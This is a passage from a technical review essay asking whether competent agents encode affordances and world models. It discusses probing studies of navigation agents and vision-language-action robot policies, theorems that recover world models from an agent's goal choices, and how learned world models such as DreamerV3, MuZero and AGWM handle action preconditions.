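The same problem is more serious in Kuske and VanRullen's *Sensorimotor Affordances in a Global Latent Workspace* (2025). They trained an agent for 10 million steps on Obstacle Tower, a 3D game of jumping and puzzles, and recorded 850,000 pairs of images and actions. They then trained a separate network to link a compressed version of each image to its paired action in a shared 32-dimensional space. When the network was given only the image, its output matched the agent's action 74% of the time, a measure they call "affordance accuracy". Images also clustered by action more clearly in the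 shared space than in a network that had only learned to compress them.

Kuske and VanRullen trained this space after the agent had finished learning, so it isn't evidence about the agent's own features. The labels are also the actions the agent chose, not all the actions that were possible. If the agent could have walked forward or jumped and it walked, a prediction of "jump" would be marked wrong. The clusters are unsurprising because this network learned from the actions and the comparison network did not. The 74% is also hard to interpret without knowing how often the agent's most common action occurred. Jumps were rare, so always guessing "no jump" would usually be right.

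### A field of values around the body

Bufacchi, Somervail and colleagues, in *Egocentric value maps of the near-body environment*, use a simpler model to show how learning to act could produce features that depend on the body. An object moves down a small grid, and the agent earns a reward when the object touches a particular part of its body. The agent learns Q(s, a), the future reward it can expect after taking action a in state s. After each step it updates its estimate:

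Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) ]

Here r is the reward the agent has just received, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ it could take next. The learning rate α sets how much one experience changes the estimate, and γ is the discount factor.

Suppose γ is 0.7, contact earns a reward of 1, and the object is directly above the agent's hand. Staying still is worth 1 if the object is one row away, 0.7 at two rows and 0.49 at three. These values form a field that is centred on the hand and fades with distance. If the object is two rows up and one column to the side, staying still is worth nothing to an agent that cannot move, but 0.7 to an agent that can move sideways, because that agent can wait one step and then move under the object. The field therefore grows when the agent has more actions.

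In networks trained in this way, the share of units whose activity depended on the object's distance from the body rose from 28% near the input to 68% near the output. When agents were given a tool that made the object easier to touch, the units' response field expanded only after training with the tool. An agent could succeed more often as soon as it held the tool, so the field depends on what the agent has learned and not just on what its body can do, which fits the idea of a changing target.

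The values aren't purely affordances, because an object with a higher reward produces a larger field even if it is no easier to touch. They are also the network's output, so finding them in nearby layers isn't surprising. Bufacchi and colleagues could recover something closer to an affordance, the probability that an object would hit the body within three steps, from a weighted sum of activations in the second half of a network, although the agent had only ever learned from one step at a time. But this was a grid world in which the network received coordinates, so it didn't have to learn to extract them from images.

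The model is meant to explain how people and monkeys respond to objects near the body. In *An Action Field Theory of Peripersonal Space*, Bufacchi and Iannetti (2018) argue that these responses fade gradually with distance and also depend on tool use and on whether the object is pleasant or threatening. *Idiosyncratic representation of peripersonal space* links how people represent nearby space to the success of their own and other people's actions. If watching someone else succeed has this effect, a person's own skill can't be the only cause.

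### Do better navigators represent more of what they can reach?

Dwivedi, Roig and colleagues (2022), in *What do navigation agents learn about their environment?*, probed agents for whether they could reach particular points around them, which is close to an affordance. In simulated rooms, some agents had to find a named object, and others had to reach a given point using a sensor that always showed the distance and direction to that point. For each task, the researchers trained one agent with a frozen vision network already trained to classify photographs, and one with a small vision network that learned from scratch. They compared these agents with untrained versions.

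All the agents received the images from the same walks, which a person had deliberately steered into obstacles. Each probe read an agent's memory layer, and the researchers tested the probe in rooms they had not used to train it.

| Agent | Success at its task | Could a probe decode reachable points? |
|---|---|---|
| Object search, pretrained vision | 45.8% | yes, much better than the other three object-search networks |
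| Object search, vision learned from scratch | 12.4% | poorly |
| Object search, both untrained versions | not applicable | poorly |
| Travel to a point, pretrained vision | 92.5% | yes |
| Travel to a point, vision learned from scratch | 87.8% | yes |
| Travel to a point, both untrained versions | not applicable | yes |

In object search, the more competent agent had the better representation. Its probe had an ROC-AUC of 0.75 for the point straight ahead. An untrained version of the agent with the same pretrained vision network also did poorly, so training the rest of the network must have helped. The two trained agents had different vision networks, though, which might have contributed to the gap between them.

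The agents that travelled to a point were far more successful, but a probe could also decode reachability from their untrained versions. This was partly because of their sensor, which measures the distance to the target. If that distance has just changed, the agent must have moved, so the place behind it is reachable. When Dwivedi and colleagues replaced the sensor's readings with noise, training still made no difference to how well the probe could decode reachability from the agent with pretrained vision, but it did improve decoding from the agent that had learned to see from scratch. So whether training adds information about reachability seems to depend more on the task and on what the vision network already provides than on how competent the agent becomes.

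They also tested whether the agents used this information, by fixing the units most useful to the probe at their average values. In object search, this made the agent's routes less efficient but raised its success rate, perhaps because it explored more. In travel to a point, fixing even 50 of the 512 units had almost no effect. Other units in the layer may also store the information, but these results give little sign that a 92.5% success rate depends on it.

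### Following an agent as its skill grows

A more direct approach is to test the same agent repeatedly during training. Liu and Borisyuk (2024), in *A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning*, saved agents at 36 points while they learned to reach a hidden target in a maze. In some episodes a pink wall closed a shortcut, so a unit that responds to the wall also carries information about whether the agent can take the shortcut.

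Each agent trained with a fixed probability that the shortcut would be open. Agents trained with a probability of 0.1 saw the wall in 90% of their episodes, but by the end of training they took the shortcut only about half the time it was open. Those trained with a probability of 0.3 or more almost always took it when they could. Early in training, the agents that saw the wall most often had the units most sensitive to it. Later, the agents that used the shortcut more had more sensitive units, although they saw the wall less often. Liu and Borisyuk conclude that using a cue to navigate strengthens its representation more than seeing it often does.

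However, a skilled agent takes different routes when the shortcut is open and when it is closed, so its images and memory differ for reasons other than the wall. The researchers addressed this problem for a related measure, how different an agent's activations were on its way to the shortcut and on its way to the long route. They made all the agents repeat the actions of one agent that used the shortcut about 60% of the time. The activations still became more distinct with training, so training had changed the features and not only the data. But the differences between agents from different training conditions shrank or disappeared, so some of the original effect came from the data.

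However, this measure tracks the agent's planned route, not which routes are possible. The sensitivity to the wall is closer to an affordance, but Liu and Borisyuk did not repeat that analysis with fixed actions.

### More skill without new visual features

Some robot policies become much more successful with little change in how they process images. *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) studies vision-language-action models (VLAs) before and after reinforcement learning. The timestep modules, a small part of the action expert, receive only the number of the current refinement step, so they adjust the rest of the expert in the same way whatever the robot sees or is told to do.

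Reinforcement learning raised Pi0.5's success on ManiSkill, a set of simulated tasks, from 42.2% to 89.1%. When the researchers restored the original weights everywhere except in the timestep modules, success was still 87.5%. Restoring only the timestep modules reduced it to 49.4%. Changes that don't depend on the image could therefore produce about 97% of the gain. They can still affect how later layers respond to visual information, but the policy did not have to learn a new way of recognising, say, a graspable object.

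This isn't true of every policy. GR00T N1.5's success rate on LIBERO rose from 54.4% to 90.3% with the timestep modules and the other changes together, but only to 61.3% with the timestep modules alone and 57.9% with the other changes alone.

Oh and colleagues also separated successful episodes from failures using the directions in which reinforcement learning had shifted Pi0.5's activations. On four of the five benchmarks, this worked almost perfectly even in the policy from before reinforcement learning, with ROC-AUC scores of at least 0.986. The activations already contained information about success, which the training seems to have used. But the scores average over whole episodes, so they may partly reflect failures that had already happened.

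Much of this information may not come from robot training. In *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success* (2026), Zhang, Nie and colleagues collected 1,400 successful and failed attempts at simulated tasks. They labelled every frame of a failed attempt 0 and every frame of a successful one 0.99ⁿ, where n is the number of steps left, so the label rises towards 1. They then trained linear probes to predict the labels from the features of different networks.

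| Source of the features | Share of variance explained on unseen tasks |
|---|---|
| Pi0.5 | 55% |
| OpenVLA | 55% |
| DINOv2, trained on images alone | 51% |
| CLIP, trained on images and captions | 51% |
| Random projection | 39% |
| Robot's own joint and gripper readings | 11% |
| Pi0 | 7% |

The features of two networks that had never controlled a robot predicted success almost as well as those of the best policies, and an untrained random projection reached 39%. Pi0, which is also a robot policy, did far worse than any of them. Learning to act is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for features that predict success.

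The researchers also compared pairs of frames from the same task and the same time step, so that a probe couldn't rely on either. Probes on Pi0.5 picked the frame with the higher label about 92% of the time. The researchers' control swapped the labels within pairs at random and scored 50%, as any probe would on that test. Running the same pairs through DINOv2 would have been more useful, because it would show whether robot training adds anything once task and time are fixed.

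Zhang and colleagues then used the probe to choose among 16 movements that Pi0.5 had generated. On a plate-pushing task, success rose to 44.3%, compared with 33.7% when they chose at random and 26.7% when the policy acted normally. The selection method also ran each movement in the simulator and used the simulator's reward, so the probe was not responsible for the whole improvement.

### Fine-tuning can also erase features

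Training a policy on robot actions can damage the features it gained from pretraining. *Don't Blind Your VLA* (2025) describes a "representation collapse", in which this training squeezes varied features into a narrow range. *Enhancing Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models by Preserving Pretrained Representations* (2025) also finds that visual features deteriorate, and links this to weaker performance with distracting objects, new viewpoints or reworded instructions. The first paper counters the damage by keeping the policy's features close to those of a separate vision model, and the second by freezing part of the visual encoder.

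*PriorVLA* (2026) gives an example of such damage. A pretrained policy answered questions about images coherently, but after full fine-tuning on a robot task its answers were unreadable. This evidence comes from a small set of examples, not a benchmark. In tests of OpenVLA on a real arm, *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that the fine-tuned model's predictions depended only weakly on the image, and attributes this mainly to biases in the training data.

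Narrower training can have similar side effects. In *VLA-Retain* (2026), researchers retrained the visual parts of five models to cope with either new camera views or sensor noise, which usually made the models less robust to other changes. But the damage isn't inevitable. *Actions as Language* (2025) argues that it depends on how much the robot data differ from what the model has already learned, and describes the robot's actions in ordinary language to reduce that difference. *GEAR-VLA* (2026) reports that pretraining on pointing, trajectories and videos of manipulation improved a model's understanding of affordances while preserving its general understanding of images, though this result is from before the model learned to control a robot.

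An agent can behave poorly even when it still encodes the relevant feature. In *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026), Pi0.5 and GR00T N1.7 often failed to target the object named in the instruction, but a linear probe could identify that object almost perfectly, both before and after fine-tuning.

These studies show that a policy can get better at its own tasks while its features become less useful for other tasks, so a more competent policy does not always have richer features. None of them tests whether a feature for what the robot's body can do survives training.

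### Controls for a sound test

To show that competence produced an affordance feature, an experiment has to rule out several simpler explanations.

An *untrained network* shows how much a probe can read from the images and the architecture alone. Without this control, Dwivedi and colleagues could have concluded that training produced reachability information that was already there.

An *equally trained network on matched data* has the same architecture, images and number of updates, but a different objective. DINOv2 and CLIP don't qualify, because they learned from other images. If they have a feature, robot training isn't necessary for it, but comparing them with a robot-trained network can't show what that training adds.

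Changing an agent's body while keeping the images the same shows whether a feature represents passability or gap width. Evidence that signals from the body help a network learn is not enough to settle this. *Minimal Embodiment Enables Efficient Learning of Number Concepts in Robot* (2026) reports that a control that altered these signals worked almost as well as the intact version, and concludes that the body helped by imposing a useful structure on learning, not by providing information.

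The last control checks that a probe isn't just decoding the network's next action. A robot in front of a wall is usually about to turn, so a probe might detect "turn" and appear to detect "blocked". The human-steered walks in Dwivedi and colleagues' study only partly prevent this, because each network still computes the action it would have taken. *ActProbe*, which detects failures from actions alone, shows how much information an action can carry. One solution is to compare only situations in which the network produces the same action. Another is to train a probe on the action alone and measure how much adding the activations improves its predictions.

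The probe also needs a check. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) trains probes of increasing size on both real and shuffled labels. If a larger probe improves as much on the shuffled labels as on the real ones, it is probably memorising examples.

| Study | Untrained network | Matched data, other objective | Changed body | Guard against next action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsay and colleagues | yes | yes, roughly | no | yes, for immediate movements |
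| Bufacchi and colleagues | no | no | yes, with a tool | no |
| Kuske and VanRullen | no | yes | no | no |
| Dwivedi and colleagues | yes | no | no | partly |
| Liu and Borisyuk | no | no, but fixed actions in one test | no | no |
| Zhang and colleagues | partly, a random projection | no | no | no |

No study has all four controls. The only one that changes the body does so in a grid world without images.

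### An experiment that could settle the question

The doorway robot could provide a stronger test. An engineer would simulate robots of many widths with identical cameras and give the policy each robot's width as a number, so that the same image could be paired with any of those widths.

*OmniAct* (2026) suggests that this is practical. Its single policy controls many robot arms, and for the same task it grasps from above with one arm and from the side with another. Removing the description of the arm lowered its success by only 5.1 percentage points, because the policy could partly infer the arm's body from the images and joint readings. In the doorway experiment, the engineer would therefore have to keep the robot's body out of view and remove other clues to its width.

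The engineer would train the policy by reinforcement learning and save copies when it got through 20%, 50% and 90% of the doorways its body could fit through. For each copy, a passive twin with the same architecture and starting weights would learn to predict the next image, using the same number of images from that copy's attempts. Like the passive kitten, the twin would receive images from movement it didn't control.

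All the networks would then process the same images, paired with the same widths. The engineer would train probes to predict whether the body fits, which can be calculated, and how often that copy gets through, which takes repeated attempts to measure. The most informative cases are doorways that the robot fits through but the copy usually hits. To keep the probes from decoding the next action instead, the engineer would use only moments when the active network gives the same command for every doorway, such as "drive straight" from several metres away.

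| Result | Route it would support |
|---|---|
| "Fits" is easier to decode from a skilled copy than from its passive twin | training signal |
| "Fits" is easier to decode from the 90% copy's twin than from the 20% copy's twin | data |
| Activations follow each copy's own success rate, even in doorways where the body fits | changing target |

More than one of these could be true. If none were, and the probes worked just as well on an untrained network, competence would have added nothing that they could detect. If a skilled copy had a feature for "fits", the engineer could replace the feature's value with one recorded from a wider robot, leave the image unchanged, and see whether the narrow robot turned away.

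## Must a competent agent contain a model of what its actions do?

A mathematical proof might show what every competent agent has to contain, which experiments on particular networks can't. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that intelligent behaviour can come from reacting directly to the world, without an explicit internal model of it. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) set a limit on this view in *General agents contain world models*. They prove that if an agent reliably achieves enough different multi-step goals, its choices between goals reveal the transition probabilities of its environment, which together make up a world model.

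### Recovering a probability from a robot's bets

Consider again the robot arm whose smooth fingers lift a wet cup 70% of the time. An experimenter who doesn't know this number can recover it by giving the robot a goal with two alternatives:

- turn the wrist left, then try to lift the cup ten times and succeed at most k times
- turn the wrist right, then try to lift the cup ten times and succeed more than k times.

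The robot puts the cup back after every attempt and has to use the same "close and lift" command each time. It can't influence how many attempts succeed, so its first turn of the wrist is effectively a prediction about the number of successes.

| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k | Better bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | right |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | right |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | left |
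| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | left |

The experimenter raises k from zero and notes the value k* at which the robot first turns left. For n attempts, the estimated chance of success is

(k* − ½) / n

An ideal robot switches at k = 7, which gives an estimate of 0.65. With a hundred attempts, it would switch at 70, for an estimate of 0.695. If an engineer adds rubber pads that raise the true chance to 0.95, the switch with ten attempts moves to 10 and the estimate becomes 0.95. The experimenter needs only the robot's first move for each k, and doesn't have to look inside the robot or watch it lift anything. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome produces a full world model.

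The robot doesn't have to bet perfectly. Richens and colleagues assume that its chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − f times the best possible chance. (They write δ for this shortfall f, but δ has another meaning below.) If f is 0.4, the robot may make the worse bet at k = 7, where the two chances are fairly close, but not at 6 or 8. The estimate is then either 0.65 or 0.75. In general,

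error ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((d − 1)(1 − f)) )

where p is the true probability and d is the depth of the goal, meaning the number of sub-goals in the sequence. Ten attempts have a depth of 21, because the wrist turn is one sub-goal and each attempt adds two, making the attempt and getting the required result. For the wet cup and f = 0.4, the bound is 0.19. It shrinks as goals get longer, so even an agent with a large shortfall must encode an accurate model if it keeps within that shortfall on very long goals.

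An agent that pursues only immediate outcomes can be competent without a model of what its actions do. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can be optimal even though its choices reveal nothing about the size of any transition probability. A robot that always chooses the best grasp needs to know which grasp is best, but not whether it works 90% of the time or 9%. Yet that success rate determines whether the grasp is an affordance.

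### A theorem about afforded actions

The 2026 paper by Khetarpal and colleagues limits the claim to state-action pairs in a given affordance set, those whose outcomes are close enough to an intent. Its Theorem 1 therefore recovers a partial model. The actions are whole skills, such as "pick up the orange block", each with its own ready-made controller. The theorem makes four main assumptions:

- The agent can get from every state to every other state, and at least one state affords two actions.
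- The policy is deterministic, so it always makes the same choice in the same situation.
- On a randomly drawn task of depth n, the agent's regret exceeds ζ with probability less than δ. Regret is the best possible chance of completing the task minus the agent's own chance.
- Whether the agent exceeds this limit on one task is independent of whether it does so on another.

The chance of a large error in the recovered model is then limited by

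Pr( error ≥ φ + ε ) ≤ ρ^(nε) / (1 − ρ)

with

φ = ½ √( (1 + ζ) / (n(1 − ζ)) ) and ρ = 2√( δ(1 − δ) )

Here φ is a characteristic error and ε is any amount by which the actual error exceeds it. At ζ = 0.1, φ is about 0.078 for n = 50 and 0.039 for n = 200. If δ is 0.05 and n is 50, the chance that the error exceeds φ by 0.1 is at most about 0.028. So if the experimenter's estimate for a grasp is 0.7, the true value probably lies between about 0.52 and 0.88, which is too wide a range to tell whether the grasp works at least 80% of the time.

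The limit depends heavily on how often the agent exceeds the allowed regret. The table gives the maximum chance of exceeding φ by 0.1, with "no limit" where the formula gives a number above 1.

| δ | n = 50 | n = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.028 | 0.0000001 |
| 0.2 | no limit | 0.058 |
| 0.3 | no limit | no limit |

Even these figures are optimistic, because n is the depth of the tasks in the theorem but the number of attempts in the proof, and n attempts have a depth of 2n + 1. If an agent is competent only up to depth 50, the proof can use at most 24 attempts. This raises φ from 0.078 to 0.113 and the chance of exceeding φ by 0.1 from 0.028 to 0.24.

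The assumption that failures are independent is probably the least realistic. Suppose a robot bets as if it had a 50% chance of lifting the wet cup, when the true chance is 70%. In a test with 50 attempts, it would switch bets at 25 instead of 35 and make ten wrong bets in a row, each with a regret above 0.1. If failures were independent and each had a probability of 0.05, the chance of all ten would be about one in ten trillion. But a single wrong estimate causes them all. An agent could therefore exceed the regret limit on few tasks overall and still have a very inaccurate model of one object.

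### What the theorems leave open

Neither theorem shows that the agent stores its model in a readable form. A robot might have only a list of bets for the cup: "right" for k up to 6 and "left" from 7 onwards. An experimenter could calculate 0.65 from this list, although the number is not stored in the robot and no part of the robot predicts what will happen to the cup. Brooks could accept such a robot, since it has no explicit model.

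The theorems also don't show that the agent consults a model when it acts, as Richens and colleagues acknowledge. The conference lists their paper as *General agents need world models* (2025), but the later title replaces "need" with "contain", which is closer to what they prove.

They do infer that a sufficiently capable network must encode a world model in its activations, because the activations determine its choices. However, the extraction combines the agent's choices under many goals, while a probe usually reads a network as it pursues one goal. A probe could therefore fail to find a world model even in a network that satisfies the theorem's conditions.

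For affordances, the main gap is that competence at afforded actions doesn't establish that an agent knows which actions it can't perform. Khetarpal and colleagues take the set of afforded actions as given and compare the agent with the best agent that has the same set. If the set excludes driving the 75 cm robot through the 60 cm doorway, the tasks never test that action. One policy could encode that the robot will hit the frame and another that it will get through, and both could satisfy the theorem.

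The original theorem covers actions that fail, because it includes every action in every state. An agent that satisfied the theorem's assumptions would never bet that the wide robot would get through the doorway even once. But the theorem requires the agent to be competent at goals involving actions that never work, and the 2026 version drops this requirement.

Even for skills in the afforded set, the theorem recovers only policy success, the chance that a skill works with its existing controller, and not achievable success.

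### Is the required competence realistic?

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, object that no realistic agent can be uniformly competent. They prove that if a deterministic agent responds only to the current state and is less than optimal, its shortfall exceeds any fixed limit at some goal depth, because small errors add up. For example, if an agent is 1% less likely than an optimal one to complete a step, and a goal requires that step 69 times, its chance of achieving the goal is less than half the optimal chance.

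This doesn't refute Richens and colleagues, because their theorem fixes a maximum depth. Their proof also requires competence on only a small set of either-or goals, not on every goal of that depth. But an agent's model may well be accurate in some places and wrong in others, so Lu and colleagues test one transition at a time. If an agent bets well on one transition, they can put an upper bound on its model's error there, even if the agent fails elsewhere. In one experiment, at a goal depth of 100, their bound was 0.67 percentage points, compared with 5.31 for the original theorem.

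They tried this in a simulated maze with 625 states. The agent found near-optimal routes when they placed a key and a door at transitions that had passed the test, but it often got stuck in loops when they placed a pen and paper at transitions that had failed. However, the test requires the true transition probability, or a good estimate from a simulator or recorded data. It can therefore confirm that an agent encodes something the tester already knows, but it can't be used to find an unknown probability.

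Lu and colleagues also show why an extracted model is unreliable for goals on which the agent performs badly. They can construct a false model of the environment in which the same behaviour would count as competent. Conversely, Richens and colleagues note that an agent may have an accurate model but plan badly, in which case their procedure may not recover the model.

The theorems also require an unusual kind of competence, which is skill at making an opening bet. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose partly at random, provided their shortfall is below one half, and to agents that cannot fully observe their surroundings. But because the goals have no time limit, an agent can move at random after its bet and still eventually complete all the required attempts. As Cifuentes points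 out, the agent reasons only at the first step. A clumsy robot could therefore satisfy the theorem by betting well, and excellent motor skills would not make up for poor betting.

Cifuentes adds that the result for partly observed environments might not hold if the agent is penalized for taking too long. That result also relies on goals about the true state of the world, which an agent might achieve without being able to tell that it has. If the goals concern only what the agent observes, it may need no knowledge of the underlying world. For example, if every state looks the same, the agent could be optimal without that knowledge.

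Ordinary training goals reveal much less about an environment than these bets do. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) finds that a policy that is optimal for a single reward gives an observer S log₂ A bits of information about an environment with S states and A actions. For 20 states and 5 actions, this is about 46 bits, which is only partial information about what the actions do, since a full world model has up to 1,900 independent probabilities.

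### How far do present agents meet the assumptions?

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their procedure on simulated agents in an environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Each agent learned from 500 to 10,000 random steps. For goals of depth 50, the average error in the extracted probabilities fell from 0.157 after 500 steps to 0.034 after 10,000. Every agent failed some goals completely, which violates the theorem's assumptions, yet the average error still shrank with goal depth at about the predicted rate.

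However, these agents chose their actions by planning with an explicit learned model, so the experiment shows only that the procedure can recover a model that is already there. The agents in Lu and colleagues' experiments also planned this way. A stronger test would use an agent trained without a world model. Khetarpal and colleagues ran experiments in which a simulated arm moved blocks close together, but these don't provide such a test, because the researchers prompted a language model to predict what actions would do and didn't extract anything from a policy.

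Current robot policies don't fit the assumptions well. A robot that spills coffee beans may be unable to restore the original state and try again. Pi0.5 starts each sequence of movements from random numbers, so it isn't deterministic, although Cifuentes's extension might cover this. When Grant and colleagues told it not to do a task, it usually did the task anyway, so it is unlikely to follow an instruction such as "succeed at most six times".

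Depth is another obstacle. Even if each of the five tasks in a CALVIN sequence counted as one sub-goal, a depth of five would allow only two attempts. At ζ = 0.1, φ would then be 0.39, which is almost useless for estimating a probability.

Richens and colleagues see a closer match in agents trained to follow goals written in temporal logic, a formal language with terms such as "next" and "eventually". Their proof uses the same language, and they suggest applying the extraction to these agents in future work. A test of whether such an agent represents the limits of its body would also have to include bets on actions that cannot succeed, such as driving the wide robot through the narrow doorway.

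## Do learned world models keep track of which actions are available?

The theorems recover a world model from an agent's choices, but in many agents the world model is a separate network, and researchers can inspect its predictions. An agent that plans with such a network needs to know which actions it could execute at each future step. For example, if a robot is still latched to its charger, a plan that begins with driving away will fail.

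### How a latent world model imagines the future

A *latent* world model predicts how a compressed description of the scene will change, instead of working directly with pixels. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, present a widely used example, DreamerV3, which learned to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human demonstrations. At each moment it goes through four steps:

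1. A recurrent network updates its memory h from the previous memory, the previous description z and the last action a: hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁).
2. A dynamics predictor uses this memory to guess the new description before the new image arrives.
3. An encoder computes the actual description zₜ from the image and the memory.
4. Three output networks use hₜ and zₜ to reconstruct the image, predict the reward, and predict whether the episode will continue.

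Training reduces the errors of the output networks and the gap between the guess and the encoder's description.

To imagine the future, DreamerV3 skips the third step and uses the guess in place of the encoder's description. An *actor* network picks an action, the model updates its memory and makes the next guess, and the cycle repeats without any new images. These *imagined rollouts* are 16 steps long, and the actor learns from them which actions lead to high rewards.

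None of the output networks predicts whether the agent can execute an action. The recurrent network accepts any action in any state and always produces a next state.

### Predicting outcomes and checking preconditions

Suppose a robot's recordings always show it unlatching from the charger before it drives, so "drive forward" is always followed by movement. If an imagined rollout starts with the robot still latched and the action "drive forward", a model trained on these recordings will probably predict that the robot moves. The model's error on the recordings could still be close to zero, because they never show the robot trying to drive while latched.

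Recordings of failed attempts would help a world model learn which actions are available. In many simulators an unavailable action does nothing, so a model that has seen enough failures could learn to predict that the scene will stay the same. But an available action, such as waiting, may also change nothing, so this prediction alone doesn't show that an action is unavailable. In a board game, however, an illegal move has no outcome to predict.

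*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) describes inverse models, which predict which action caused an observed change. These don't directly predict which actions are available either.

Kim (2026) argues in *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* that a model trained only to predict observed transitions may learn which events occur together without learning what a different action would have done. *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* (2026) points out that training measures the error for the recorded action, while a planner compares alternative actions. A model can therefore have a low error even if its predictions barely depend on the action.

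*Breaking Habits* (2025) shows how this can happen with a precondition, using a seven-square corridor with a key at one end and a door at the other. The agent always starts on the same square between them, fetches the key and walks to the door. Whenever it is between the start and the door, it already has the key, so it can learn to rely on its location and ignore the key. If someone then places it there without the key, it still heads for the door. The example is about a policy, but a world model trained on the same walks could learn the same shortcut and predict that the door will open even without the key.

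Planning can make such errors more harmful. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) explains that a planner searching for the best predicted result tends to find actions whose results the model overestimates, often far from the training data. Its method enforces the limits on admissible commands in a separate step after the search.

### Illegal moves in MuZero's search

Board games offer a simple test, because the rules define exactly which moves are legal. AlphaZero, a program that plays Go, chess and shogi, used a simulator to look up the legal moves at every position in its search. Its successor MuZero, described in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019), has no simulator. It is trained to predict the reward, the value of a position, and a policy that gives each move a probability.

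MuZero rules out illegal moves only at the root of its search tree, the current position, where the real game supplies the legal moves. It does not rule out any moves in the imagined positions that follow. Schrittwieser and colleagues explain that this works because the network quickly learns not to predict moves that never occur in its training games.

The search formula shows why this is usually enough. At each imagined position, the search follows the move with the highest score, which is approximately

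score = Q + 1.25 P √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the average value found for the move so far, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and P is the probability the policy gives it. N counts the visits to all moves from that position, and n counts the visits to this one. When N is 100, an untried move with P = 0.3 gets a bonus of about 3.8, while an untried illegal move with P = 0.0001 gets about 0.001, so the search will hardly ever try the illegal move.

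MuZero may give a legal but terrible move a probability near zero, just as it does an illegal move. It can therefore avoid illegal moves without representing the difference between illegal moves and bad ones.

In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained versions of MuZero with a decoder that draws the positions the model imagines during search. In Gomoku, where the first player to get five stones in a row wins, one search tree included a stone placed on an occupied point. It also continued after Black had won, and White then completed a row of five. The decoded boards became blurry in these impossible positions, which suggests that the positions were unfamiliar to the model, but the search doesn't use this blur to reject moves.

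These positions did little harm. The predicted values stayed accurate for about ten steps past the end of the game, as MuZero's training encourages. In Go and Gomoku, longer searches still improved play. In the Atari games Breakout and Ms. Pacman, performance fell once the search reached thousands of simulations, perhaps because errors in the predicted values built up.

*Assessing Policy, Loss and Planning Combinations in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a similar system that does predict the legal moves at every imagined position. Because these predictions are sometimes wrong, the search gives moves predicted to be illegal a low value instead of ruling them out. Khetarpal and colleagues' search similarly gives unlisted actions a small probability.

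### AGWM's graph of prerequisites

*AGWM* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gives a DreamerV3-style model an explicit record of what the agent has unlocked. The paper says MuZero uses legal-move masks in planning, but MuZero has such a mask only for the first move of each search.

Their method centres on *structure-changing events*, which are actions that change the set of executable actions. If F(s) is the set of actions whose preconditions hold in state s, an event occurs when

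F(sₜ₊₁) ≠ F(sₜ)

In the survival game Craftax, crafting a wooden pickaxe is an event because it lets the agent mine stone. Taking a step normally isn't.

AGWM represents these dependencies as a graph of milestones, with links from each milestone to those that require it. The model receives the graph as a list of zeros and ones in three parts. The first part marks the milestones the agent has achieved. The second marks the *frontier*, the unachieved milestones whose prerequisites are met. The third marks the satisfied links. Craftax has 15 milestones and 30 links, so its list has 15 + 15 + 30 = 60 entries. When the agent crafts the pickaxe, the pickaxe moves from the frontier to the achieved milestones, and stone joins the frontier.

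A linear layer turns this list into 64 numbers, e, which enter the model in two places. The recurrent network (a type called a GRU) receives them with the description and the action:

hₜ = GRU([zₜ, aₜ, eₜ], hₜ₋₁)

The decoder also receives the next step's graph when it reconstructs the next observation. Zhang and colleagues consider this input critical because the recurrent network could learn to ignore the graph. The decoder relies on the graph, so a wrong graph increases the reconstruction error.

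During a rollout, one small network predicts whether an action causes an event and another predicts the next graph. A milestone can be achieved only if its prerequisites are met, and it then stays achieved. This suits permanent unlocks, but not actions that become unavailable again, such as crafting after the wood runs out or driving after the robot latches back onto its charger.

Zhang and colleagues say that the graph "gates" the rollouts so that the model considers only feasible actions. But in their equations the graph is just an extra input, and nothing excludes infeasible actions, so the model can still predict an outcome for an action that the agent can't execute.

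The researchers designed the graph's milestones and links by hand for each environment, and the training labels come from the environment's state. At test time, the model updates the graph from its own predictions.

### Prediction errors in eight environments

Zhang and colleagues trained AGWM and a plain model without the graph on expert recordings. They gave each model ten real observations and compared its predictions for the next eight steps with what happened. The table lists the average errors, multiplied by 1,000. MiniHack errors can't be compared with Craftax errors because the two environments use different kinds of observation.

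| Environment | What an event does | Longest chain of events | Plain model | AGWM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KeyDungeon | a key lets the agent open a door | 1 | 10.64 | 5.63 |
| Forage | one of six items disappears | 1 | 11.58 | 6.95 |
| Harvest | one of eight items disappears | 1 | 263.4 | 21.19 |
| MiniHack | a potion lets the agent cross lava | 2 | 1,496 | 1,021 |
| Relay | each of four items unlocks the next | 3 | 621.3 | 6.11 |
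| Crafter | tools and tables unlock further crafting | 3 | 5.07 | 5.56 |
| Cascade | each of five items unlocks the next | 4 | 205.6 | 16.78 |
| Craftax | as in Crafter, but without images | 4 | 0.0041 | 0.0894 |

The graph helped most where an event visibly changes the image. In Relay, collecting an item dulls its colour and brightens the next item, and AGWM's error was about 100 times lower. In Crafter, where crafting may change only a small inventory icon, AGWM's error was 10% higher. In Craftax, the error was about 22 times higher, though both errors were tiny. Zhang and colleagues note that Craftax's observations already list the inventory. This explains why the graph adds little, but not why it makes the predictions worse.

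Some of the gains aren't evidence that the model tracks which actions are available. In Forage and Harvest, the graph records which items the agent has collected, and collecting one doesn't unlock another. The decoder can use this record to leave collected items out of the picture.

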